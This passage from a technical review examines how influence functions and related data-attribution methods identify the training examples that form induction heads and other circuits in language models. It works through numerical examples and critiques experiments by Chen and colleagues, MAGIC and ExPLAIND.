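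Those savings may not carry over directly to circuit tracing. Nautiyal measured them in short runs (200 steps of 8 sequences) of LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. Induction heads form in the original weights, early in training. If the approach did work for full training, then besides being faster, it would use gradients from the weights that each example acted on, whereas Chen and colleagues' algorithm, as written, evaluates every example at one set of weights.

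### Scores computed before training has settled

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum, but in the middle of a formation window the average loss is still falling and its gradient is not zero.

Another problem is that the curvature may be zero or negative in some directions. If it is zero, H has no inverse, and if it is negative, the formula can reverse the sign of a score. If the second weight in the worked example had a curvature of −1, the second example would score −3, even though a gradient step on it would move that weight in the direction that increases f.

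To deal with this, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps only the part of the curvature that can't be negative. They also add a positive number λ, known as damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the inverse stable but can change the ranking. With λ = 1, the curvatures in the worked example become 5 and 2, the scores become 1.6 and 1.5, and the first example ranks first again. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

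Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what the modified formula estimates. They concluded that it approximates the solution to a different problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For an example with extra weight ε, the problem is to start from the current weights θˢ and minimise

average of D(new outputs, current outputs) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

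D is the Bregman divergence. It measures how far the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line prediction from the current outputs:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ) · (y − yˢ)

If the loss is half the squared error, the correct answer cancels out of this expression, leaving half the squared distance between the new and current outputs. The modified problem therefore penalizes changes to the model's current predictions, so θˢ is a minimum when ε is zero, even if training stopped early. The score estimates what would happen if the model fitted z slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values.

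Bae and colleagues tested this by deleting single training examples. For each of five networks trained on handwritten digits, they compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of three procedures:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the final weights | Modified problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
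| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experiments deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures for retraining are rough, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Influence scores worked well for the modified question but were close to useless for predicting the effect of retraining without one example.

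The same paper measured the sources of the disagreement. In a two-layer transformer trained on news text, the largest was computing the scores before training had converged. Bae and colleagues argue that this mostly favours the scores, because when researchers retrain a half-trained model without an example, much of the change comes from the additional training, which makes the example's effect harder to isolate.

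This defence is less convincing for a circuit that is still forming. The additional training builds the circuit, and the question is whether an example speeds up that process. A calculation that holds the model's predictions near their current values leaves out most of it. The score can still show which way an example pushes the head at that moment, but not whether the push will matter several hundred steps later.

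The modified problem has nevertheless become a standard interpretation of influence scores. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Anthropic's technical paper on models with up to 52 billion parameters, adopts it and uses the same damped curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance. Another response is the Bayesian influence function, which avoids inverting the curvature matrix by averaging over nearby weights.

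### Help that reaches the head indirectly

Mechanistic Data Attribution scores examples using only a head's own weights, so the scores leave out effects through other heads. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head, so f_ind generally also has a non-zero gradient with respect to the previous-token head's weights.

Restricting the calculation to one component can change an example's score substantially. Suppose the worked example had a third weight, in the previous-token head, with a curvature of 1 and a probe gradient of 3. A third training example with the loss gradient (0, 0, −2) would then score 6 across all three weights, twice as much as the second example. It would score 0 if the calculation included only the induction head's two weights.

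Inverting the curvature of the head's weights alone has a similar limitation, because it gives the change that would occur if every other weight in the model were frozen. In real training, other components adjust at the same time and may reinforce the change or make it unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues restricted the calculation because, they argue, adding up influence along the whole path would introduce a lot of noise and make it impossible to tell whether an example had helped the previous-token head itself or had helped the induction head through it. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain one head, but an explanation of the whole circuit should include help given to the previous-token head. They recover some of this by scoring the two heads separately, but the scores can't simply be added because one probe measures a share of attention and the other measures logits.

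They also tested whether the scores are specific to induction by taking the 100,000 highest-scoring examples for one induction head in the 14-million-parameter model and rescoring them for every other head. The scores for most non-induction heads were roughly ten times smaller. This is limited evidence of specificity, because a head whose probe has a small gradient tends to have low scores on any text. Better evidence is that the top-ranked examples for three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another and much less with those for three other heads. The ranking also stayed largely the same when they repeated the calculation with different random seeds.

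### How accurate are the scores in large networks?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a largely negative answer to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. In one test, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful instructions with a varying number of harmless ones. For harmful responses from the fine-tuned model, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence on each response was also harmful.

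For Llama 2, three influence methods succeeded at least 92% of the time when half the data were harmful. With 230 harmless examples, they succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from picking an example at random. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar internal activations, succeeded 97.7% of the time. On a set of arithmetic problems, the influence methods found an example of the right type in at least 94% of cases, and the simpler method did so in all of them.

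These results depend on Li and colleagues' assumption that an example was influential if it belonged to the same category as the response, which favours a method that searches for resemblance. They partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected, and the examples chosen by similarity produced better models on two of three datasets. That is stronger evidence, although examples can be good training material without having caused the original model's behaviour. Nautiyal also found that gradient-based scores were no better than simple alternatives at detecting planted or mislabelled examples.

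One of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that damping can overwhelm the curvature, leaving little more than a plain dot product. This fits their finding that methods with and without curvature often gave similar results. However, in their theorem they attribute the problem to the Hessian having low rank, meaning zero curvature in most directions, and low rank alone is not enough. If the curvatures are 4 and 0 and λ is 0.01, the inverse is about 0.25 in one direction and 100 in the other, whereas a plain dot product weights both equally. Damping dominates only when it is large compared with the curvature in the directions that matter.

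Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which is the problem Bae and colleagues analysed. The third is that changes in the weights don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the weights of Llama 2 by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests. This objection is based only on how far the weights moved, whereas the influence formula also accounts for the direction, through the gradient of f. In the worked example, moving the weights by (2, 1) raises f by 5, while moving them the same distance by (1, −2) doesn't change f.

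A fairer test of the scores is to remove data and retrain. Researchers remove many random subsets, predict the result of each removal by adding up scores, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. Nautiyal did this with a small transformer and got a correlation of 0.64 with the curvature correction and 0.59 without it. In a test with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, chance variation was too large to tell the methods apart.

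*MAGIC* tested existing methods, including EK-FAC, and reports a much lower correlation. When random 1% subsets were removed from an image classifier's training data, the methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.25 with the results. For a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, the methods did no better than guessing.

The new method in that paper reached 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two tasks. It differentiates through the training run itself, so it doesn't assume a minimum. It starts from the final weights and works backwards one step at a time, calculating how f would respond to a small change in the weights at each step and using this to work out how much each example in the batch contributed. An example gets half the credit if later training would have undone half of its push, and more than full credit if later training would have amplified it. The Gauss-Newton approximation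 can't represent such amplification because it treats no direction as having negative curvature. This could be a serious omission when a circuit forms abruptly.

This approach would also benefit circuit tracing because following an example's effect through every weight in the model would include its contribution to the previous-token head as well as to the induction head, although it would not separate the two. A single probe takes a reasonable amount of compute, three to five times as much as training the model. The compute rises in proportion to the number of quantities, so scoring every head in a model would take a lot of it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to estimate the scores for many quantities together.

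The scores warrant caution because the method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and ordinary training often doesn't. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what happens afterwards. That would suit the 14-million-parameter model, whose induction window starts at step 1,000, but Chen and colleagues had to score examples from the first step for the three larger Pythia models.

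The other concern is the size of the removals. The predictions in *MAGIC* became less accurate as the share of data removed rose from 1% to 20%, and Bae and colleagues found that treating effects as linear caused sharply larger errors as removals grew. For the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues remove nearly 10% of the scored examples at once. They choose examples that push the head in the same direction, whereas the effects of randomly chosen examples partly cancel out. Even exact influence scores could therefore mispredict how much such a removal would delay the circuit.

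## What happens to a circuit when its highest-scoring examples are removed or repeated?

Chen and colleagues tested their rankings on the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In each model, they picked one induction head and one previous-token head, ranked the training examples separately for each head, and retrained the model on altered data.

### How much data the experiments changed

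In a removal run, they masked the top-ranked examples, which means cancelling their gradients. In a repetition run, they kept all the original data and inserted a second copy of each top-ranked example at a chosen step. The controls masked or inserted random examples in the same quantity. These were the sizes:

| Model and head | Steps scored | Examples scored | Removed | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
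| 14M, induction | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 31M, induction | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| 70M, induction | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 160M, induction | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 (9.8%) | 100,000 (12.2%) |
| 14M, previous-token | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 100,000 (8.1%) | 100,000 (8.1%) |
| 31M, previous-token | 0–1,099 | 1,126,400 | 110,000 (9.8%) | 110,000 (9.8%) |
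| 70M, previous-token | 0–899 | 921,600 | 80,000 (8.7%) | 80,000 (8.7%) |
| 160M, previous-token | 0–699 | 716,800 | 10,000 (1.4%) | 70,000 (9.8%) |

Chen and colleagues say that all of these runs change at most 10% of the examples. The repetition run for the largest model's induction head exceeds that limit, while the removal run for the same model's previous-token head is far below it. They report the smaller number in a footnote that gives no reason for it.

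The percentages are shares of the examples that received scores. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, training had already used 1,024,000 sequences before scoring began, which were not candidates for removal. The 100,000 masked examples therefore make up about 5% of what the model would have seen by step 2,000. In the other seven cases, scoring starts at the first step, so the percentage is a share of all the data up to the end of the window.

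Repeating an example changes when the model trains on it as well as how often. The copies for that same induction head were inserted at step 900, so the model trained on each copy before the original. If the copies fill batches of the usual 1,024 sequences, they also add about 98 steps of training. A run with the same number of random examples inserted at step 900 gets the same extra training, so it is a fairer comparison than an unaltered run.

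### The effect on the heads

Chen and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked examples consistently delayed or weakened both types of head, while removing random examples had a negligible effect. Repeating the top-ranked examples made the heads form faster than repeating random ones did. In most cases, though, the scores eventually reached similar levels after either removal or repetition.

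These results appear as curves, and the text doesn't give the length of a typical delay in steps or the largest gap between the scores. The summary published at the ICML conference accurately describes the interventions as controlling the circuits' "emergence rate".

In most of the runs, the top-ranked examples are therefore a blocking set only at some steps. It would help to know whether the head catches up before or after the window ends, because the masking applies only within the window. If it catches up inside the window, the remaining 90% of the examples were enough. If it catches up later, new examples that resemble the masked ones may have helped.

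In a separate set of 25 runs on the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues inserted 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, and the induction head strengthened more as the number rose. Spreading real high-scoring examples over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better than inserting them all after step 900. They suggest that a sudden burst of unusual text disrupts training. Varying the number of examples removed would be more useful for finding a small set responsible for the circuit. The 1.4% removal is a hint that experiments may not need to remove as much as 10%, but it involved a different head and model from most of the other runs.

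The head scores measure only attention, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether the induction head contributed to correct predictions. They gave the 14-million-parameter model sequences containing a random pattern A B C, then a gap, then A B again, and measured how much the logit of C dropped when they set the head's output to zero. The removal, repetition and control runs ranked in the same order by this drop as by prefix-matching score. Removing or repeating the examples therefore changed how much the head helped the model copy, as well as where it attended.

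When Chen and colleagues repeated the top-ranked examples while training the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, the induction score dropped early on. They interpret this as a sign that the induction heads formed faster. An extended run of the 14-million-parameter model gives this some support, because its score also fluctuates and dips slightly after peaking, and a head that peaks sooner could dip sooner. However, the disruption they blame for the poorer results of concentrated insertion could also cause an early drop, and the extended run doesn't show which explanation is right.

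Retraining also doesn't show how the examples affected a head. Removing an example removes its effect on the whole network, so removing the highest-scoring examples for the induction head may have affected that head partly by slowing the formation of the previous-token head.

### How concentrated is the influence?

For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% of examples with positive scores account for up to half of the total positive influence. Chen and colleagues report that the scores in all four models follow a power law with an exponent close to 3.

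If the exponent describes the density of scores, meaning that the density at score s is proportional to s⁻³, then the highest-scoring fraction q of the examples covered by the law holds a share √q of their total influence. Suppose the law holds within the top 10%, and those examples hold half the total. The top 1% of all positive examples would then hold

√0.1 × 50% ≈ 16%

of the total, and the top 0.1% would hold 5%. High-scoring examples matter much more than average ones, but no handful of examples dominates.

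The paper draws two conclusions that seem to conflict. It concludes from the distribution of scores that a sparse subset of the data disproportionately drives the circuit's formation. But it also concludes, from the retraining results, that the head's eventual formation is a collective effect of the training data and doesn't depend on a sparse subset. The second conclusion is better supported because it comes from retraining, while the first relies on estimates.

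The share of influence could be misleading, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the positive scores add up to 100 and the negative scores to −60, for a net total of 40. If the scores simply added up, removing examples that hold half the positive influence would leave a total of −10, and the remaining data would have a net negative influence on the head. The real figures may be less extreme, since Chen and colleagues report only that the positive total is substantially larger than the negative one. Even so, permanently losing half the positive influence should visibly change the final score, and in most runs it didn't.

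The head probably recovers because the remaining examples become more influential once the top-ranked ones are removed. The head stays weak for longer, and ordinary text with a repeated name or phrase keeps strengthening it. The original scores can't include this extra influence because they come from a run in which the top-ranked examples were present. Chen and colleagues give a related reason, that induction reduces the loss on such a wide range of text that many different examples reinforce it.

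### What the 95% experiment implies

The induction head's score still rose noticeably when a random 95% of the examples in the window were masked, which is the most striking evidence against the idea that a small set of examples is necessary.

The paper doesn't make clear which steps the masking covered, and the strength of the result depends on this. It describes the run alongside experiments that changed the data only in steps 1,400 to 1,500. If the masking covered just those 100 steps, the result is fairly weak, because the head had the full data for the rest of its formation window. If it covered the whole window, from step 1,000 to step 1,999, the result is more convincing, because the head strengthened on about 51,200 examples instead of 1,024,000.

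Masking 95% of a batch also doesn't make the training steps 95% smaller, because Pythia models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A smaller gradient can therefore still produce a step of roughly normal size, though its direction will be noisier. This makes the result better evidence of how many different examples the head needs than of how much training it needs.

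Suppose the stronger reading is right, and 99% of all random selections of 5% of the examples would let the head reach the chosen threshold. Suppose also that adding examples never hurts it, so that a blocking set must share at least one example with each of those successful selections. A random 5% selection misses all the members of a set of size b with a probability of about 0.95ᵇ, so

0.95ᵇ ≤ 0.01, which gives b ≥ 90.

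Blocking the head would require removing at least 90 examples, which is a conservative lower bound. At the other extreme, if all the examples were interchangeable and the head needed any 51,200 of them, researchers would have to remove 972,801 to block it. Removing 100,000 would leave about 18 times as many as it needed.

The top-ranked examples clearly work better than random ones, so the examples aren't interchangeable, and the size of the smallest blocking set is presumably between these limits. Chen and colleagues' one reported run can't establish the 99% figure either. But the results make it unlikely that the induction head depends on a few special documents. High-scoring examples from other stages of training can also replace those in the window, which further suggests that the head depends on a type of text rather than on particular examples.

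A few thousand high-scoring examples might still be enough for the head to form with the rest of the window masked, and the 95% experiment is a reason to look for such a set. The main removal and repetition runs don't test this, because they all keep at least 90% of the original examples.

### What kinds of text rank highest?

The highest-ranked examples for the 14-million-parameter model include an XML file of colour settings, in which each colour has a long block of encoded data that closely resembles the previous block. Another is a list of university courses in which consecutive entries contain the same link, hundreds of characters long. The top examples also include some PHP code, a topology question whose LaTeX notation keeps recurring, and a text that consists of "Aczg" repeated over and over.

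Encoded data and long links are useful for teaching induction because knowledge of language is little help in predicting them. Their characters look random at first, but when the same string appears again, a model that can find the earlier copy can predict almost all of them.

Some of the meaningless text is a less convincing match for an induction head. One top-ranked example contains a long run of the letter A, which a model could continue by repeating the current token without looking for an earlier occurrence. An induction head would also predict another A, so the example can still strengthen the head.

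The highest-ranked examples are different for two larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They include an alphabetical list of words beginning with "emb", a table of months and values, and a list of search phrases for chewable magnesium tablets, each misspelled differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract repetition. In the word list, for example, each word begins with "emb" but ends differently, so copying what followed the previous "emb" would usually give the wrong ending.

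This possibility rests on a small number of displayed examples. The OLMo-2 models also trained on different data from Pythia, so the contrast could come from differences in the data available to rank. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the OLMo-2 models to check whether those examples affect the heads.

Text selected by influence strengthened the induction head more than control text matched for repetition, predictability and subject area. So repetition, the obvious feature the Pythia examples share, doesn't fully explain their effect.

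Perhaps the two kinds of text differ in which tokens are hard to predict. One text could repeat "of the" many times and contain a separate stretch of random characters, while another could repeat the random characters and contain "of the" only once. They might have similar average repetition and predictability, but looking back at earlier text would help with the difficult tokens only in the second. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their matched comparison also applies only to added text, whereas the main removal runs use random examples as the control. Removing equally repetitive text with lower influence scores would be a stricter test.

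*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a follow-up that traces how fine-tuning examples affect a model's refusals, argues that the original method is better at finding influential examples than at showing which shared properties make them influential. Researchers can form hypotheses about those properties from the list of XML files and repeated strings, but they need further experiments to choose between them.

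The attention-only probe may give weaker results because attending and copying depend on each other during training. An example pushes a head to attend to a position only if copying information from there would reduce the loss. If the head's value and output matrices don't yet copy anything useful, training does little to improve its attention. A probe that ignores those matrices could therefore miss examples that improve attention indirectly by making copying useful.

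### One head or several?

In the 14-million-parameter model, removing or repeating examples chosen for one induction head also changed the scores of the other induction heads in the same direction. This fits the heavy overlap between their top-ranked examples. Some of the weaker induction heads changed a lot and others barely changed, but no head started or stopped performing induction. One induction head is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the others in this model.

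The 160-million-parameter model was less stable. Chen and colleagues report, as a preliminary observation, that one head in the induction circuit stopped behaving like an induction head. Its score fell by 0.26, while other heads' scores rose. For comparison, the main induction head in the ordinary run of this model scored 0.508 at the end of the window. Chen and colleagues think that larger models may redistribute the work among their heads as they train.

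Suppose one head's score falls from 0.50 to 0.24 while a second head's score rises from 0.15 to 0.40. In an experiment that tracks only the first head, the score would drop by about half. But the highest score in the model would fall only from 0.50 to 0.40, and the sum of the two scores would hardly change. The experiment would have found examples that affect which head performs the task, but the model might have lost very little of its ability to perform it.

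The logit test would not solve this problem, because it also removes one chosen head at a time. A measure of the whole model's behaviour is more informative. Chen and colleagues found that the models' general ability to use earlier context rose and fell with the induction scores, which suggests that other heads did not fully compensate for the changes. This finding does not settle which parts of the model should count as the circuit.

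### Does a function have only one circuit?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each function in a language model has one circuit. The study used GPT-2 and described circuits as sets of connections between components. In its main task, the model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model succeeded if it gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

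A first search found a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. A second search added a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both got every test sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

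Another result complicates this evidence that the model contains several independent circuits for one task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, close to guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit couldn't take over, either because it needed some of the 96 connections it shared with the first or because other parts of the model interfered with it.

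The two circuits are related in the same way as blocking and sufficient sets of training examples. Removing the first circuit blocks the task, and the second is sufficient for the task when everything else is turned off. If adding connections never hurt performance, the two circuits would have to share at least one connection, and they do. So a small overlap can be essential even when two circuits look almost completely different.

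Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that got 86.7% of the sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing connections one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant. Researchers who remove heads one at a time could similarly underestimate the importance of heads in an induction circuit.

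They argue that their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads described in earlier work, which are mostly inactive until researchers disable the main heads. Chen, Luo and Pan's observation about the 160-million-parameter model differs from both because the heads changed roles during training, when their weights could still adapt.

The number of different circuits depends partly on how strictly researchers define success. Many sets of connections might pass a test that only requires choosing the right one of two names. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method and compared circuits that only had to do this naming task with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. A stricter definition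 narrows the choice considerably but still doesn't lead to a single circuit.

Their main tests cover the naming task, grammatical agreement and code documentation, so they don't directly show that the induction circuit has the same ambiguity. They also examine finished weights and don't identify which training examples formed the alternative circuits. But if two circuits that share few connections can perform the same function, the examples that rank highest for one may not rank highest for the other.

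Researchers can still use a single head to choose which examples to remove, but a better test of the result is how well the whole model continues repeated random tokens. If the model can still do this after the chosen head's score drops sharply, the removed examples mattered to that head but weren't necessary for the model's ability.

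## Does it matter when in training the examples are seen?

Chen and colleagues ranked training examples with an algorithm that evaluates every example at one set of weights, although the model trained on them at many different steps. A page of repeated phrases may change a head a lot partway through the formation window, but very little before the head copies anything useful or after it already works well.

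A score computed at the beginning or the end would therefore rank the page low, even if training on the page strengthened the head considerably in between. A score computed with weights from the middle of the window can instead be too high for a page that the model trained on at step 50, when the head could not yet respond.

### Adding up an example's effects

One remedy is to add up what an example did at each step where the model trained on it. If a step of plain gradient descent has learning rate η, an example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z). This changes a quantity f by roughly −η ∇f · ∇L(z). TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is based on adding up such products of gradients over training:

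estimated effect of z on f = −Σ_s η_s ∇f(θ_s) · ∇L(z, θ_s)

The sum is approximate because it uses the gradient of f at the start of each step, and that gradient can change during the step. Suppose f = w² and one step takes w from 1 to 3. The gradient at the start is 2, so the estimated change is 2 × 2 = 4, but f actually rises by 8. The average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct change of 4 × 2 = 8. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

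Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, deal with both problems. For a network trained with AdamW for N steps, they prove that

f(θ_N) = f(θ_0) − Σ_s Σ_k ḡ_s · u_{s,k} − Σ_s ḡ_s · r_s

Here ḡ_s is the average gradient of f along the straight line between the weights before and after step s. The vector u_{s,k} is training example k's contribution to that step, and r_s is the contribution of weight decay. The minus signs appear because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss.

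AdamW also has a memory. At each step it follows a running average of past gradients, so an example continues to move the weights after its batch has passed. With a typical setting, an example's gradient gets 10% of the weight in the average at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. The formula keeps track of this:

u_{s,k} = Σ_i α_{s,i} ∇L(x_k, θ_i) / (√v_s + ε)

The sum covers every step i up to s whose batch contained example k. The factor α_{s,i} combines the learning rate, the fading weight in the running average, and any weighting of examples in the batch. The term v_s is Adam's running estimate of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

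Each dot product is a sum over weights, so researchers can split the total change in f further, into one number for every combination of step, example and weight. The proof also covers the loss and the activations inside the network, so in principle researchers could split the change in a probe function for an attention head the same way. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their method can identify circuits.

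The "exact" division between examples is incomplete because the formula doesn't split up v_s, which depends on every example in the recent batches. If one example's gradient is large enough to raise v_s, all the other examples' contributions shrink, but the formula doesn't attribute this effect to the example that caused it.

### Checks and costs

Software can't calculate the average gradient ḡ_s exactly, so it averages the gradient at several points along each step. With 10 points, the reconstructed outputs gave the same answer as the original network in 99.7% of cases for a cat-and-dog classifier and 99.8% for a handwritten-digit classifier, but only 74.8% for a small transformer trained on addition. With 100 points, all three matched the original every time. The transformer result suggests that the gradient can change a lot within one step, in which case a sum that uses only the starting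 gradient could be badly wrong.

This check shows that the numbers add up correctly, but not that they identify what matters. Eichin and colleagues therefore also ranked the digit classifier's weights by importance and set all but the highest-ranked to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains after each round of removals, and its outputs stayed closer to the original network's.

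The memory needed grows with the product of the numbers of steps, weights, training examples and outputs. For the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and the 1,024,000 sequences scored for its induction head, a table with one number for each combination of weight and sequence would have about 14 trillion entries, even without separate entries for each step. Restricting the table to the induction head's 16,384 weights would still leave nearly 17 billion entries.

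Researchers can save memory by skipping steps or, if they only want to know which layers changed, by adding up the examples first. For the digit classifier, reconstructions were still accurate with little more than half the steps. Even so, one full round of scoring in the small-network experiments took about 20 hours on an H200 graphics processor, while all the training and retraining took less than 5 hours on part of an older A100.

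### What changed during training

The addition network learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 4,000 such problems. By step 800 it solved nearly all of them but almost none of the test problems. Its test accuracy then reached 100% at step 1,939. Researchers call this delayed success on new problems grokking.

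According to the decomposition, the final layer, which turns the network's internal vectors into answers, had most of the influence while the network was memorising. The attention and middle layers became more influential as a general method formed. Near the end, the input and final layers adjusted to fit the method in the middle layers, and the relative influence of weight decay grew.

Eichin and colleagues tested this account by copying the trained attention layer and the first middle layer into a new network whose other weights were random. The new network solved new problems within 200 training steps, without the usual period of memorisation. This is good evidence that those layers contain most of what the network needs to generalise, though it doesn't show which training problems formed them.

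The scores for individual problems are more relevant to circuit tracing. After memorisation, a training problem's influence on a test problem through the final layer came to depend on the difference between their answers. At first, the influence was strong when the answers differed by a multiple of 2, but the pattern then shifted towards longer cycles. The influence of a problem with the answer 10 on one with the answer 12 could therefore change during training. However, the network trained on all 4,000 problems at every step, so the experiment can't show what would happen if it saw some of them earlier or later.

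The second case was EuroLLM, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training, but not every step in between. At each checkpoint, they assembled a new batch with the original mix of languages, performed one update on it and decomposed the resulting change in loss on a separate batch. The average change was −0.000605, and the decomposition reproduced it with an average error of less than 0.0000001.

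Until about step 60,000, changes in the layers that process each position separately accounted for most of the improvement. After that, the attention layers became more important. These results are based on 37 simulated updates, not the actual path between the checkpoints. The training sequences were also added together before scoring to reduce computation, so the results don't show which texts drove the change.

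### Why an exact share is not a counterfactual

Even a perfect account of what each example contributed to a training run doesn't show what would have happened without that example. Suppose a circuit's score is f = ab, where a is the strength of the previous-token head and b is the strength of the induction head. Both start at 0. Example P raises a to 1 at the first step, and example Q raises b to 1 at the second.

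The score stays at 0 in the first step because b is still 0, so P gets a share of 0. It rises from 0 to 1 in the second step, so Q gets a share of 1. These shares add up exactly to the final score, but P gets no credit even though the circuit could not have formed without it. If P were removed, a and the final score would both stay at 0, which makes P a blocking set on its own. In a real network, losing P could have an even larger effect, because training on Q might do little to form the induction head without the marks that the previous-token head supplies.

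The method in *MAGIC* works backwards through training to calculate how a change in a at the first step affects the final score, so it would give P credit in this case. A share can also be too large. If a later example would have raised a anyway, removing P would make little difference, even if P contributed a lot in the original run.

Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not causal explanations. They tested whether the scores could predict the effect of training on different subsets of images. None of the methods tested did well, and their scores were roughly as good as TracIn's and slightly worse than those of TRAK, another attribution method.

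A total over all of training can also hide opposite effects. If an example improves a prediction by 3 units early in training and worsens it by 3 units later, its total is 0, the same as for an irrelevant example. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods such as TracIn. It proposes measuring influence separately at successive checkpoints and attributing a behaviour both to the data and to the period when the data had their effect.

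### Influence as a covariance

The classical influence function requires a settled minimum and an invertible curvature matrix, neither of which a half-trained network provides. Lee and colleagues instead use the Bayesian influence function, which considers many possible settings of the weights. A setting w gets a probability proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−Σ_i β_i ℓ_i(w))

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and β_i is the weight given to that example, normally 1. Settings that fit the data better are therefore more probable. Raising β_i shifts probability towards settings with a low loss on example i. Differentiating the average value of f with respect to β_i gives

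influence of i on f = E[ℓ_i] E[f] − E[ℓ_i f] = −Cov(ℓ_i, f)

where E means the average over settings and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose two settings are equally probable. In one, the loss on example i is 1 and a head scores 0.4. In the other, the loss is 3 and the head scores 0.2. The influence is 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Extra weight on example i makes the first setting more probable, so the head's expected score rises.

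To apply this at a checkpoint, software starts from the saved weights and takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while another term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. It records the losses at each step and calculates their covariances. Researchers still have to choose the strength of the pull, much as they choose the damping in the classical method.

Lee and colleagues let all the network's weights vary, so their scores can include help that reaches an induction head through a previous-token head. However, Chen and colleagues take f to be the performance of a particular head, while Lee and colleagues use the loss on other text or tokens. Their scores are therefore about what the model can predict, and only indirectly about its circuits.

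### Why influence might peak or change sign

The theory behind this approach, singular learning theory, describes learning as a trade-off between fitting the data and staying simple. With n examples, it compares solutions by

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for simpler solutions. The solution with the lower total is more probable. If a complex solution reduces the average loss by 0.01 but has a λ that is 5 higher, the simple solution is preferable until n reaches about 4,170, and the complex one is preferable after that. Near the switch, both have substantial probability.

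Call the two solutions U and V, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. The within-phase part is the average of the covariances inside each solution. The between-phase part is

p(1 − p) × (gap for i) × (gap for j)

where each gap is the example's average loss under U minus its average loss under V. Suppose the gaps are 2 and 1. At an even split, the between-phase term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. When the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.18. It disappears when one solution has all the probability.

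Influence should therefore tend to peak during the transition, most strongly for examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign. If the within-phase covariance in this example is −0.3 throughout, the total covariance is −0.3 well before the transition, −0.12 at a 90 to 10 split and 0.2 at an even split. Influence is the negative of the covariance, so giving example i more weight would raise the loss on j at first, lower it in the middle of the transition and raise it again afterwards.

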